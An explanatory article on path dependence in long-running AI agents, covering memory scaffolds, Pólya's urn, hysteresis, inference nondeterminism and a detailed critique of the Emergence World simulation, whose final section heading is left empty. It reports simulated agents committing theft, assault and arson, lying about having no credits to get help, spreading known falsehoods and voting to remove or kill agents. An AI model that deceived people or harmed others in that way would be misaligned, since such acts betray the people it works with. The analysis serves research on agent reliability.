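# Path dependence in AI agents: how small early differences grow, or fade, over weeks of operation

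## What path dependence means for an agent that keeps running

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop, with a record of what has happened so far and tools that may let it search the web, run code, send email or spend money. Some agents now run for days or weeks. The Emergence World experiment, for instance, ran five simulated towns of agents for fifteen days. During runs this long, an agent acts more and more on material it helped produce, such as its own notes, the files it edited and the replies to messages it sent. A chance event on the first day may still affect what the agent does in the third week, or its effect may fade within hours. An agent is path-dependent when the long-run outcome depends on which early events happened, with the model, the set-up and the starting point held fixed.

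### How history gets into the loop

The model's trained parameters normally stay the same while an agent runs, so any day-to-day changes happen outside the model. At each step the model reads its context, which is all the text it is given, including instructions, recent messages and the results of earlier actions. It then produces more text, which may be a request to use a tool. *Memorix* (2026), a paper on agent memory, describes how the surrounding software handles such a request. The software intercepts it, runs the command and appends the result to the context, and the model continues from there. This software, called the scaffold, also supplies the tools, stores memory and determines what the model sees at each step.

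A context has a limited length, and weeks of work exceed it. When the scaffold opens a fresh one, the new session "begins with no memory of what came before", as the AI company Anthropic wrote in a post that VentureBeat quoted. Agents usually carry information between sessions in persistent memory, which consists of notes, summaries or files that remain when the context is cleared and that the agent reads later. The documentation for Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes a standing instruction for the model to check its memory directory before doing anything else, record progress as it works, and assume that its context might disappear at any moment.

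Suppose an agent orders stock for a small shop and can buy from two equally good suppliers, North and South. On the first morning it reads its instructions and finds an empty memory folder. It emails North only because the model's word choice is partly random. North replies and ships, and the shop now has an account there. The agent writes a note that North answers quickly. Overnight the scaffold clears the context. The next morning the agent reads the note, orders from North again and adds a line about the good service, though it has no evidence that South is worse.

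History entered through the context on the first day, through the note on the second, and all along through the world itself, where the account with North exists whether or not the agent has a note about it. A survey, *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), writes the part that runs through memory as two equations:

aₜ = π(xₜ, R(Mₜ, xₜ), gₜ)

Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, xₜ, aₜ, oₜ, rₜ)

At each step, the agent's action depends on its current input, what it retrieves from memory, and its goals. The agent then updates its memory using the old memory, the input, the action, feedback from the environment, and any reward signal. Each action can therefore affect later ones through memory. The survey warns that one bad entry can corrupt the memory for many steps.

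An agent's path also depends on what its scaffold discards. Anthropic's engineering post *Scaling Managed Agents* points out that the standard ways of fitting a long task into a limited context all involve irreversible choices about what to keep, and that it is hard to know in advance which text later steps will need. Anthropic's remedy is to keep a complete log outside the context, from which the agent can recover old events. But a log can't undo an action in the outside world. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes how a retrieved statement introduces a false assumption, the assumption persists in memory, and the agent then acts on it, changing an external system in a way that restoring a saved copy can't reverse. The paper also cites an analysis of 1,794 coding-agent trajectories (a trajectory is the full sequence of observations, actions and results in one run), in which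 the first error typically came early and its symptoms much later.

### The definition and its look-alikes

None of this yet shows that the early event matters in the long run. In *Path Dependence*, Page (2006) distinguishes between history influencing what happens in a given period and history influencing the long-run distribution of outcomes. Long-run influence implies influence in at least some single periods, but the reverse does not hold. Page's example is early Stuart England, where eligible men took turns in elected office. Who held the seat at any moment depended on who had held it before, yet over time each man held it about equally often. Similarly, if an agent's notes lead it to alternate between North and South, its next order depends on its last one, but its yearly totals do not depend on where it began.

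Page also distinguishes path dependence from the sensitivity to initial conditions studied in chaos theory, where a small difference in a deterministic system's starting point leads to a different outcome. Two runs of a path-dependent process can start identically and end differently, because early random events change the odds of later ones without determining them.

*PATH-Bench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines path dependence in agents in a way that experimenters can measure. They keep the model frozen, let the agent work through a history of tasks, and then give it a fixed probe task. Performance is path-dependent when the expected score on the probe varies with the content and order of that history. In a preliminary study, changing the order of the same tasks could change which agents ranked best. The experimenters chose the order in that study, but the history of an agent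 left alone for weeks depends on chance, other people and its own earlier actions, so a small accident can grow.

Several other things can look like path dependence, most obviously a difference between models. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) reports that when copies of the same model debated each other for twenty turns, the conversations ended in regions of style and content characteristic of that model. Selected debates repeated with new random seeds ended in comparable regions. If one model's shop ends up with North and another model's shop with South, the most likely cause is a difference between the models.

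Drift is a change in an agent's behaviour over time, and it can be the same in every run. Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, let fifty agents message one another freely on three simulated social platforms, and ran that world ten times from identical starting conditions. In all ten runs, contact was broad at first and then narrowed to a small set of lasting pairs. Because this happened every time, a quarrel or silence in one world's first hours cannot explain the narrowing in general, though someone who had watched only that world might have blamed it.

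Some differences between runs are just noise, meaning they don't affect the outcome. Two runs of the shop agent will almost never produce the same text. One may check prices before writing to the supplier and the other afterwards, but both end the month with the same stock at the same cost. Whether a difference counts as noise depends on which outcome is being measured, so the experimenter has to name the outcome before looking at the runs.

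Path dependence in training is a separate subject. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) explains that small differences in a network's initial weights can lead to a different trained model, much as a ball on the ridge of a roof may roll down either side.

### Pólya's urn

A toy model shows the conditions under which an early accident has lasting effects. An urn starts with one red and one blue ball. At each step, we draw a ball at random and return it with another ball of the same colour, and we repeat this indefinitely. In the shop's case, drawing a red ball represents an order from North, and the extra red ball represents the note and the account, which make the next order from North more likely.

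Suppose an urn holds one red ball and one blue ball, and each ball drawn is put back with another of the same colour. The first draw is equally likely to be red or blue. If it is red, the chance of red on the next draw is 2/3, and after a second red it is 3/4. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (Pemantle, 2007) gives the central result that the share of red balls always settles down, but at a random value. For an urn that starts with one ball of each colour, every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. One urn may end up 9% red and another 63%, yet to someone watching only one of them, its share looks like a fixed property of the urn.

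The effect of the first draw follows from the same theorem. After a red first draw, the process is an urn that starts with two red balls and one blue, and red's long-run share x has probability density 2x. The chance that red ends in the majority is the area under this density from 1/2 to 1, which is 1 − 1/4, or 75%. A single random draw has therefore raised red's chance of a majority from 50% to 75%, leaving blue with a 25% chance.

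If we instead return the drawn ball without adding another, every draw has an even chance of being red, and the share of red draws tends to one half whatever came first. After a thousand draws, the first one contributes a thousandth of the total. The first draw is equally random in both urns, but Pólya's urn has reinforcement, meaning that each draw changes the odds of the draws that follow.

Early draws also influence the outcome more than late ones. The first moves the share of red from 1/2 to 2/3 or 1/3, while the hundredth adds one ball to 101 and moves the share by less than one percentage point. Anyone inferring causes from records could miss this difference, because the two draws predict the eventual majority equally well. Pemantle shows that the probability of a sequence of colours depends only on how many of each colour it contains. Someone who learns only that the hundredth ball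 was red can therefore give red a 75% chance of the eventual majority, just as if they had learned only that the first was red. The hundredth draw predicts the result because it reflects an existing imbalance. The first draw had no earlier draws to reflect, so its predictive power comes entirely from its effect on later ones.

Page does not call this urn path-dependent, because the order of past events doesn't matter. He coins "phat-dependent" (an anagram of "path") for processes in which only the set of past events matters. The urn is path-dependent under the broader definition used for agents, in which the long-run outcome depends on which early events happened. Real agents probably depend on the order of events as well. For example, a warning that arrives before an agent has written its summary of the week can have a different effect from the same warning a day later.

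Reinforcement alone does not guarantee a lasting effect. If each draw from an urn adds a ball of the opposite colour, the share of red returns to one half. The same is true if each draw adds 1,000 balls of the drawn colour and just one of the other, which Pemantle notes many people find counterintuitive. But in that urn the average lead of one colour shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/1001), where n is the number of draws, so halving the lead takes roughly 10^150 times as many draws. Over any period that anyone could watch, this urn is hard to tell from one with permanent lock-in.

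Page uses the ergodic theorem to show that a process with a finite number of states, unchanging rules and some route from every state to every other has a single long-run distribution, whatever its history. But the process may take so long to reach that distribution that the prediction is meaningless. For an agent, "long run" therefore has to mean a stated date, such as the end of the third week. Some states also have no route back, because an agent cannot undo actions such as sending an email.

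### Attractors and hysteresis

An attractor is a pattern of behaviour that runs tend to reach from many starting points and then keep. A marble released anywhere inside a round bowl settles at the bottom, and rolls back there after a nudge. A marble dropped onto an egg carton may settle in any of several hollows, depending on its first few bounces. Attractors can therefore cancel path dependence by erasing early differences when only one is within reach, or preserve it when there are several.

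Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, measured how much foreign text it takes to move a model's output from one cluster of similar texts to another. He fed a small model its own output for thirty steps and inserted the foreign text along the way. When the loop retained only the latest 12,000 characters, an insertion of 400 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) pushed about 36% of runs out of their original cluster, and they were still outside it at the end. When the loop retained the whole history, the figure was about 50% at 400 tokens and 75 to 80% at 1,500. The loops were short, used no tools and ran on a model that is now old, but the results suggest that how long a disturbance lasts depends heavily on what the scaffold keeps.

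Hysteresis is a state that persists after the influence that produced it has gone. A sewing needle stroked with a magnet, for example, stays magnetic after the magnet is taken away. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, tested an agent for hysteresis by replacing its cautious description of itself with a decisive one, letting it build up memories under the new description, and then restoring the original text. A second model scored how decisive the agent's answers were. The score was 2.0 at baseline, 7.0 after the change and 5.4 after the restoration, so 68% of the shift remained. The experiment used only five test tasks and one model family, so the exact figure could easily differ in other tests.

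*CrystalMem* (2026) reports a related effect from changing the size of the memory store. Four standard memory systems had their storage cut to a quarter of the original allowance and then fully restored. Restoring the space did not recover the deleted notes, and the systems levelled off at 71 to 89% of their earlier capability.

### Telling path dependence apart in practice

The test for path dependence is to start the same agent many times from the same state, in what are called replicate runs, and check whether early events predict late outcomes. For the shop, this might mean doing forty runs and recording which supplier each agent contacted first and which supplier gets most of the orders on day 21. If twenty runs began with North and twenty with South, and North leads in about half the runs of each group, the first contact did not matter, however much the runs differ in other ways. If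 North leads in fifteen of the runs that began with North but only five of those that began with South, the pattern matches Pólya's urn and is hard to explain by chance. Two runs in each group would be too few to tell whether the first contact mattered.

Different endings alone don't show path dependence, because they could come from an early event or from luck near the end. In Kaplanski's main setting, pairs of identical, undisturbed runs ended in different clusters about 35% of the time. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) compared successful and failed runs by the same model on the same task, measuring how closely each followed the usual route to a solution. The two groups were statistically indistinguishable halfway through, and a clear gap appeared only after three-quarters of the run. Early events predicted little on this measure, but because it is based on tool choices, it could miss other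 early differences, such as a mistaken belief.

When a possible turning point comes after the first few steps, prediction runs into the problem of the hundredth ball, and the experimenter has to intervene. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a run's full state, and a fork is a new run started from that copy. Forking the shop agent on day 5 and deleting the note about North from half the copies would show the note's effect. Alisch and colleagues did something close to this when they swapped accumulated memories between saved copies of agents, and the recipients' measured behaviour moved about 60% of the way toward the donors'. Forks from successive days can also show how much of the final outcome is already fixed by a given day.

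## Five simulated towns run for fifteen days

Emergence AI, a New York company, reported that small first-day differences in its Emergence World simulation had grown into large ones by the second week. That would be path dependence if chance produced the early differences. The company ran five simulated towns in parallel from 29 March 2026, each with ten agents and the same map, rules, tools and starting resources. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran every agent in one town, Gemini 3 Flash in another, Grok 4.1 Fast in a third and GPT-5-mini in a fourth. The fifth town mixed the four models. The company published the main results in a May blog post, *Emergence World*, and its researchers followed in June with fuller figures, the agents' prompts and an audit of the agents' lies.

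### How the towns worked

The same ten characters lived in every town, each with a profession and a written role. For example, Flora was a resource strategist, Anchor was a conflict mediator and Kade was a risk researcher. They could visit about 40 places, read live news and search the internet. They acted only by calling tools. The more than 120 tools included ones for sending messages, writing blog posts, voting, punching, stealing and setting fire to buildings.

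Each agent lost energy constantly and died if it ran out. Recharging cost credits, and each agent started with three. Agents could earn more by pitching their recent work at a regular grant round, where the other agents voted on who deserved the money. They could also ask a neighbour for credits, or steal up to ten at a time.

Each agent had three persistent memory systems: a store of dated events, a diary in which it summed up its experience, and a record of its relationships. At every turn, the scaffold rebuilt the agent's prompt from stored material and added a section called the agent's "soul", a list of beliefs the agent had written about itself. The researchers describe this section as overriding all other context, so a belief written there on the first day could shape everything the agent did afterwards.

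Like the agents' memories and deaths, their votes could make the effects of an early accident last. A proposal passed once 70% of the agents backed it, and could amend the constitution, add a tool or permanently remove an agent. An agent named Mira cast the deciding vote for its own removal. Verdict reported that the company called this the "first recorded instance of an AI agent choosing to self-terminate".

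The prompts also gave the agents reasons to fight. Every agent had a need called influence, and the prompt listed punching and intimidation among the ways to restore it, but also described physical violence as criminal. Anchor's role called for "physical confrontations", and Blackbox, the intelligence specialist, was told to "take what you can". An agent that committed a crime was partly choosing between conflicting instructions, so the crime counts are weak evidence of how the same model would behave in an ordinary job.

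### Results town by town

The researchers scored each town on eleven indicators: survival, crime, voting, places visited, tools used, public writing, relationships, the economy, new laws, lies and other soft violations, and newly built tools.

| Town | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Votes | Confirmed deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10 | 0 | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favour | 18 |
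| Gemini | 10 | 683 | Moderate number, 55–85% in favour | 5 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 in the blog post, 237 in the June figures | Most votes of any town, close to 55% in favour | 12 |
| Grok | 0, all dead in about four days | 183 | Few proposals before the town died out | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0, all dead within seven days | 2 | None | 0 |

GPT-5-mini's agents committed almost no crimes and died because they neglected the actions they needed to survive. Grok's agents fought from the first evening. Gemini's agents all survived fifteen days of assault and arson, and they told each other elaborate stories that had no basis in the town's records.

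Claude's agents passed twelve measures on the first day, including a tax on inaction and a rule that public research claims must be testable. By the end they had added 32 articles to the constitution, compared with 15 in the mixed town, 12 in Gemini's and none in the other two. Emergence AI described the 98% approval rate as a rubber stamp, with almost no real dissent.

To find lies, the researchers had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read all 70,489 logged actions and flag suspicious ones. They then checked each flag against the record of credit balances and other logs. In the mixed, Gemini and Grok towns, 14 of the flags turned out not to be deception, and some of these were truthful complaints about thefts.

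In the typical confirmed lie, an agent asked its neighbours for help, saying it had no credits left and was about to shut down when, according to the record, it still had some. All 18 of the Claude town's confirmed deceptions were roughly of this kind. The researchers set aside 11 more flags, in which Claude agents spread false claims as part of experiments they had declared in advance. A plea sent to five neighbours counts as five deceptions, and all 29 flags came from about six episodes. The town's crime count does not capture these episodes.

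The towns that lasted mostly did better on the remaining indicators. Agents in the mixed, Gemini and Claude towns published 360, 281 and 249 posts, against 18 in Grok's town and 12 in GPT-5-mini's. The share of locations visited by at least three agents was 100% in the mixed town, 94% in Gemini's and 88% in Claude's, but only 24% in GPT-5-mini's. The mixed town had the most unequal distribution of credits, but this comparison is weak because the researchers calculated inequality among survivors only, and that town had three.

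### Did small first-day differences grow?

According to the June results, small first-day differences within any single town in which tools agents chose and how they communicated had "amplified into qualitatively different behavior" by the second week. In May, Emergence AI had proposed using the platform to study whether such differences "compound into qualitatively different trajectories by Day 30". The runs lasted fifteen days, so they can't show what happens by day 30.

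The five towns don't establish the two-week version of the claim either. In two of them, everyone died before the second week. For the other three, the researchers' evidence is that the towns' cumulative crime curves separated within the first week, but those curves compare towns run by different models. Angelo (2026), in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*, correctly reported for Fortune that "each simulation netted wildly different outcomes", but a difference between Claude's town and Grok's may have nothing to do with chance events on the first day.

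The towns already differed considerably on the first day. While Claude's agents were passing laws, Blackbox punched Anchor in Grok's town, and Anchor punched back within the same minute. About an hour later, Flora threatened Anchor and then stole its credits. Five agents had broken the rules by the end of the day, and the same chains of retaliation continued until the town died out. Grok's agents turned to crime within hours, which fits poorly with the explanation the project's researchers gave in Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*, that the models did so because they had ample time to develop distinct personalities.

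Comparing agents within one of the four single-model towns would remove the difference between models but not the difference in roles. Flora and Lovely, the community anchor, started with different instructions, so if Flora becomes more aggressive by the second week, its role may be the cause. To isolate the effect of chance, the researchers would have to compare Flora's behavior across several runs of the same town.

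The study's most informative evidence on path dependence comes from running each set-up several times. Exact numbers varied between runs, but the researchers say that each town's overall character stayed the same. This suggests that the model, together with the shared prompts and rules, determined the broad outcome regardless of chance events on the first day. Later experiments with replicated societies of agents examine this kind of convergence more closely.

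The strength of the evidence depends on the number of repeats, which the researchers don't give. If each town had two equally likely endings, three runs of one town would all end the same way a quarter of the time, so agreement in one town would prove little. Agreement in all five would happen by chance only about once in a thousand tries. Rarer endings are harder to rule out. If one run in ten ended differently, three runs would miss that ending 73% of the time.

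Whether two runs end the same way also depends on what counts as the same outcome. The researchers used their judgement to sort towns into broad types with written definitions, which they didn't apply strictly. They defined "collapse" as fewer than half of the starting agents still operating before the end. Three towns meet that definition, but only Grok's got the label. GPT-5-mini's town got a label whose definition requires an intact population, although all of its agents had died. With categories this loose, path dependence could often change who died, which laws passed and who held the credits without changing a town's label.

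The researchers' appendices give daily counts for each town, which show that behaviour changed during the runs. These are raw flags from the classifier and include attempts and mere mentions of crimes, so they run higher than the crime totals. Gemini's town averaged 37 flags a day over the first eight dates and 80 a day over the next nine. Claude's town had no flags on the first nine dates and 29 from the tenth date to the end. If the experiment had stopped after a week, it would have shown no crime and no detected lies in Claude's town. Without daily counts from the repeats, we can't tell whether these changes are drift that happens in every run.

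The first-day event most likely to have had a lasting effect was also in Claude's town, where the rule about testable claims passed. The researchers say that the town's laws on testability rewarded the later experiments in which agents knowingly spread false claims, so the vote could plausibly have influenced behaviour more than a week later. But the constitution that every town started with already required proof for any claimed discovery, and several roles included running social experiments, so Claude agents might have behaved the same way if the vote had failed. Forking the run just before the vote and blocking the rule in half of the copies would show whether the vote made a difference.

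### The mixed town

In the mixed town, Claude and GPT-5-mini each ran two agents, and Grok and Gemini each ran three. The researchers counted 237 violations there, 216 of them by two Gemini agents, Flora and Mira. The researchers then compared how often each model's agents broke the rules in the mixed town and in that model's own town.

| Model | Violations per 100 actions in its own town | Violations per 100 actions in the mixed town |
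|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| Grok | 4.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Claude | 0.0 | 0.04 |

Emergence AI gave the most attention to the smallest of these changes. Its blog post describes Claude agents that were peaceful among themselves but "adopted coercive tactics like intimidation and theft" in the mixed town, and suggests that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its peers. Euronews (2026) also reported that Claude agents contributed to the mixed town's crime. The Claude agents there committed 3 violations in 8,168 actions, and one agent, Kade, was responsible for all three.

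Kade's only violations in the run came on the tenth day, when it threatened Flora and stole from it twice. Flora had by then spent days burning buildings, including Kade's home and the library, twice each. Kade's behavior is better described as retaliation than as learning a norm, since it didn't go on to treat theft as normal or steal from anyone else. If anything, this is an example of a disturbance that faded.

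The numbers are also small enough for chance to matter. Kade took 1,826 actions in the all-Claude town without a violation. At its violation rate in the mixed town, an agent would have no violations in that many actions about a quarter of the time. The three violations came close together, so this calculation overstates the evidence for a difference between the towns. The other nine Claude agents also committed no crimes in the all-Claude town, which supports the idea that the other agents in the mixed town influenced Kade, but no neighbour in the all-Claude town repeatedly burned down their homes.

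Grok's rate moved in the opposite direction, falling by about a hundred times as much. The researchers suggest that a mostly law-abiding population restrained the Grok agents, which would be an important effect of social surroundings. Elsewhere, though, they describe the same town as having a "high-violation majority". The first description is closer by headcount, since two agents committed nine-tenths of the violations.

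Another possible explanation is that Grok played different roles in the two towns. In the all-Grok town it ran all ten characters, including Flora and Anchor, whose roles encouraged them to use pressure and confrontation. In the mixed town Gemini ran those two, and Grok ran the scientist, the engineer and the intelligence specialist. The fairest comparison would use those three characters in both towns. The researchers do compare one character, Kade, whose rate was 3.6% under Grok in the all-Grok town and 0.07% under Claude in the mixed one. They take this as a sign that the model matters more than the role, but the comparison changes both Kade's model and the models running the other characters.

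The mixed town's three Gemini agents behaved very differently even though they ran on the same model. Flora broke the rules in 7.8% of its actions, Mira in 3.1% and Anchor in 0.6%, although Anchor had perhaps the most combative instructions of the three. Early quarrels or deaths may have caused these differences, but so may the agents' roles, and a single run can't separate the two. Anchor also took far fewer actions than Mira, roughly 500 against 3,300 judging by its rate, so it had less opportunity to get into trouble.

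Crime in the mixed town eventually levelled off when seven of the ten agents had died, according to Emergence AI's blog post. The company suggested that mixing models might partly prevent runaway escalation and that the population might have developed some restraint. But with only three agents left, there were fewer potential offenders and victims, so crime could have levelled off even if no agent's behaviour had changed.

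The blog post gives 352 crimes for this town, but the June breakdown gives 237. Intimidation might account for the gap, because the code repository for Emergence AI's *Emergence World* lists it under its safety indicator, while the June definition covers only punches, thefts and arson. But one of Kade's three counted violations was an act of intimidation, so the June count didn't exclude it consistently. The counts of Flora's fires also differ, with 28 in the breakdown by agent and 56 in the researchers' account of the arson campaign. These discrepancies don't change the ranking of the towns, but they make small differences between counts hard to trust.

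### Early signs and tipping points

The researchers say the towns' outcomes were essentially fixed within the first week, and they see early warning as a promising way to decide when to intervene. Emergence AI was less hopeful in May, arguing that agent societies reach tipping points where coordination either takes hold or collapses at once, so monitoring a system and stepping in when it goes wrong "may be too slow".

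Both could be true if the signs appear early but the time left to act is short. In Grok's town, a warning at the end of the first week would have come after everyone had died. The classifier flagged 51 actions on the first date, so a warning that evening would have been possible.

But early crime predicted survival poorly. By the end of the seventh date, the classifier had flagged 249 actions in Gemini's town, 127 in the mixed town and 23 in GPT-5-mini's. All ten of Gemini's agents lived, seven agents died in the mixed town, and GPT-5-mini's town had already ended by that date. Energy and credits would have been more useful for an operator to watch. The claim that early data predicted the outcome has a more serious problem, because each town ran on a different model or mixture. Anyone who knew which models were in a town, and had seen an earlier run, could have made the same prediction without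 any data from the current one. To help detect path dependence, early data would have to predict differences between runs of the same model.

The evidence for tipping points is weaker. In Grok's town the daily number of flags was high from the start, between 51 and 100 on each of the first five dates. In Gemini's town it grew over two weeks without any collapse. The sharpest change came in the mixed town, where the classifier flagged 43 actions on 7 April and 162 the next day. That burst might mark a tipping point, or it might be a single bad day in a town that had an arsonist. To show that it was a tipping point, the experimenters would need to show that a small change beforehand could have put the town on a different course, a condition that the theory of tipping points defines precisely.

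### Limits and the company's interest

The researchers disclose most of the study's limits. The published figures come from one representative run per town. They present the results as illustrations, not as a ranking of models or proof of what caused the differences. All five towns used the same ten characters. To save money, the researchers mostly used each developer's cheaper models, so flagship models might behave differently. They also acknowledge that vote and crime counts are imperfect measures of governance and safety.

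Outsiders can also check only part of the study. The researchers describe releasing logs of the representative runs, but they say only that the repeats were consistent. The repeats contain most of the information about path dependence, so publishing even a one-line result for each, with the survivors and the crime count, would make the study much more useful.

The company also has a commercial interest in the subject because it builds autonomous agents for businesses. In JDN's *Satya Nitta (CEO d’Emergence AI)* (2026), its chief executive described its mission as making such systems truly autonomous. The May blog post ends by arguing that purely neural methods can't reliably constrain agents over long periods, and that "formally verified safety architectures" must become a foundation of future systems. Dramatic results from long runs help that argument. The commercial interest is a reason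 to prefer the counts to the blog post's interpretation of them, particularly on contamination, where the two conflict, but it is no reason to doubt the logs.

A second season began on 29 June. It kept the same characters and roles, added models from Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral, and introduced staged shocks that the company calls black swan events. *AI模拟实验现失控行为*, a September article by 杨 for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reported the results. Seven identical towns had run for sixteen days, with shocks that included phishing attacks and disinformation. In one scenario, agents accepted false information from other agents without checking it and voted to kill another agent. Staged shocks are useful because the experimenters know exactly when the disturbance arrived. But, as in the first season, a different set of agents ran each town, so comparing the towns doesn't show how the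 same town would have developed without the shock.

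## How identical runs separate within a single task

The simulated towns differed in too many ways to isolate the effect of chance. On short tasks, researchers can run the same agent from the same start many times. These runs usually produce different text within the first hundred tokens, and on many tasks some succeed while others fail. It is harder to establish whether the early difference in wording is related to the later difference in outcome.

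### Why the same input gives different text

A language model produces one token at a time. It computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the software that serves the model turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The software divides each score by the temperature T, so a token with score z gets a probability proportional to e^(z/T). If one token scores a point higher than another, it is 2.7 times as likely at a temperature of 1 and 7.4 times as likely at 0.5. At temperature zero the software skips the draw and takes the token with the highest score. In either case, the chosen token joins the context and affects the scores of all later tokens.

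Identical runs can separate even at temperature zero because the model's scores vary slightly. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the result. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. Subtracting 10^20 from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. In another test, adding the same eight numbers in different orders produced 102 different totals.

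Rounding makes identical runs differ only when the order of additions changes. The lab found that a chip repeating the same multiplication on the same data gets the same answer every time. But servers process many users' requests together in a batch, and the software orders its additions differently for different batch sizes. A user's answer therefore depends on how busy the service is at that moment, which the user can't see or control. *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable* reports a test by the lab in which 1,000 identical requests to a large Qwen model produced 80 different answers, all identical for the first 102 tokens.

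A tiny change in the scores matters only where two tokens are nearly tied. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, show such a tie at the point where two runs split. One run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while the other gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. They tested four small models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. For one reasoning model, which writes out long working before it answers, accuracy on a set of competition maths problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12 combinations, and the length of its answers varied by about 9,000 tokens. Both variations vanished on that test when the researchers used 32-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. The accuracy of the two models that answered without long working varied by less than 2 points, even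 with 16-bit numbers.

Engineers can also force a server to add numbers in a fixed order, but this slows the server down. *CoRun* (2026) reports that fixed-order matrix multiplication can take up to 36 times as long as the standard version. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needed a fixed order cut the output of the whole batch by 56%, which may be why companies mostly reserve the method for debugging and verification. *Vosti* (2026) points out that a fixed order can't help if the server's scheduler or cache feeds different input into the calculation.

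Runs also differ because the timing of events in an agent's environment varies. A web search may return different results an hour later, a software test may time out on a busy machine, and a supplier's email may arrive just before or after the shop agent places its order. These differences would separate two runs even if the model were perfectly repeatable.

### Sixty thousand coding runs

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how this variation affects results on SWE-Bench-Verified, a standard benchmark of 500 real software issues that an agent must fix, with automated tests to check each fix. They combined three models, two scaffolds and two temperature settings into 12 set-ups and ran each set-up ten times on every issue, producing 60,000 trajectories.

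The best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the set-up. For example, Qwen3-32B at temperature zero scored from 19.8% to 25.2% with one scaffold. Temperature zero didn't make the scores more consistent, and it lowered the average of another model, DeepSWE-preview, from 31.4% to 20.4%. Many published comparisons run each agent only once, but Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a real improvement of 2 points typically takes about nine runs of each agent, and detecting 1 point takes 36.

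A spread of a few points makes agents look steadier than they are, because good luck on one issue cancels bad luck on another. If an agent's result on each of the 500 issues were a coin toss, its total score would still have a standard deviation of only 2.2 points. Two other measures show the variation within each task. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If c of m recorded attempts at a task succeeded, the estimates are

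pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The researchers then average over tasks. Consider two agents that each succeed on half of all attempts. If one always solves the same half of the tasks, its pass@5 and pass^5 are both 50%. If the other solves every task in five attempts out of ten, its pass@5 is 99.6% and its pass^5 is 0.4%.

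Real agents fall between these extremes. Subtracting pass^5 from pass@5 gives the chance that five attempts at the same task include both a success and a failure.

| Agent | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 | Mixed results in five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview with the R2E-Gym scaffold | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% | 37.4% |
| Devstral-2 with the nano-agent scaffold | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% | 27.1% |

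Most pairs of runs diverged within the first 1% of their trajectories. For DeepSWE-preview at its recommended temperature, the median position of the first differing token was 5, and for Qwen3-32B it was 9. At temperature zero, the medians rose only to 56 and 32, respectively.

In one pair of runs, a difference in wording may have affected the outcome. Qwen3-32B, at temperature zero, had to add a method to a component of Django, a popular web framework. The two runs reasoned identically for 93 tokens. At the 94th, one continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code". The first run then looked inside a single file, put its new code in the wrong place and broke the program. The second searched the whole directory, studied the code more carefully and succeeded.

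Bjarnason and colleagues present this as a small difference that cascaded into opposite outcomes. That is plausible, but one pair of runs can't establish it. The failing run had found the right file, and it might have put the code in the right place on another try. To test whether the 94th token mattered, experimenters would need to fork the run there, continue each version many times and compare the success rates. The researchers expect longer tasks to amplify the variation, but they didn't test this. Their scaffolds kept the complete history in the context, so their results don't include any extra variation that summarising might introduce.

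### Hidden perturbations and Lyapunov exponents

Two runs can differ internally while their text is still identical. In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) slightly altered the numbers that represent a prompt inside a small reasoning model, then generated text at temperature zero from the original and altered versions. In about 90% of pairs, the two texts matched for a while, and the runs differed only in the model's hidden states, the internal numbers it computes for each token. This difference sometimes shrank. Then, at a point where two candidate tokens were nearly tied, the runs produced different ones and diverged quickly.

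Chaos theory measures this kind of separation with the Lyapunov exponent λ, defined by

d(t) ≈ d(0) e^(λt)

where d(t) is the distance between two trajectories after t steps. A positive exponent means that small differences grow exponentially. With λ = 0.1, for instance, the distance doubles about every seven steps.

The formula suits language models poorly. Jaca and colleagues found that the distance jumped when a token changed and soon levelled off, so an exponential curve usually fitted it badly. They recommend also counting the tokens until the text first differs, as Bjarnason and colleagues did. In *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, Farid (2026) raises a more basic problem. When a model generates text, its state is the whole context, which grows with every token and never returns to an earlier state. The usual theory of long-run behaviour therefore doesn't directly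 apply, and claims about loops and attractors in generated text are really about the recent part of the text. Even a reliable exponent would only measure how fast the wording changes, which needn't affect whether the shop ends the month with enough stock.

Jaca and colleagues also varied how far back the model could read. With a window of a few tokens, the runs split almost at once. With a medium window they never split, because the altered prompt left the window before it changed any token, and from then on both runs were reading the same text. With a large window the prompt stayed in the window, and the runs split later but consistently. These results come from a single model with 1.5 billion parameters, but they show that a disturbance can vanish by leaving the context before it changes the text.

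### When successes and failures separate

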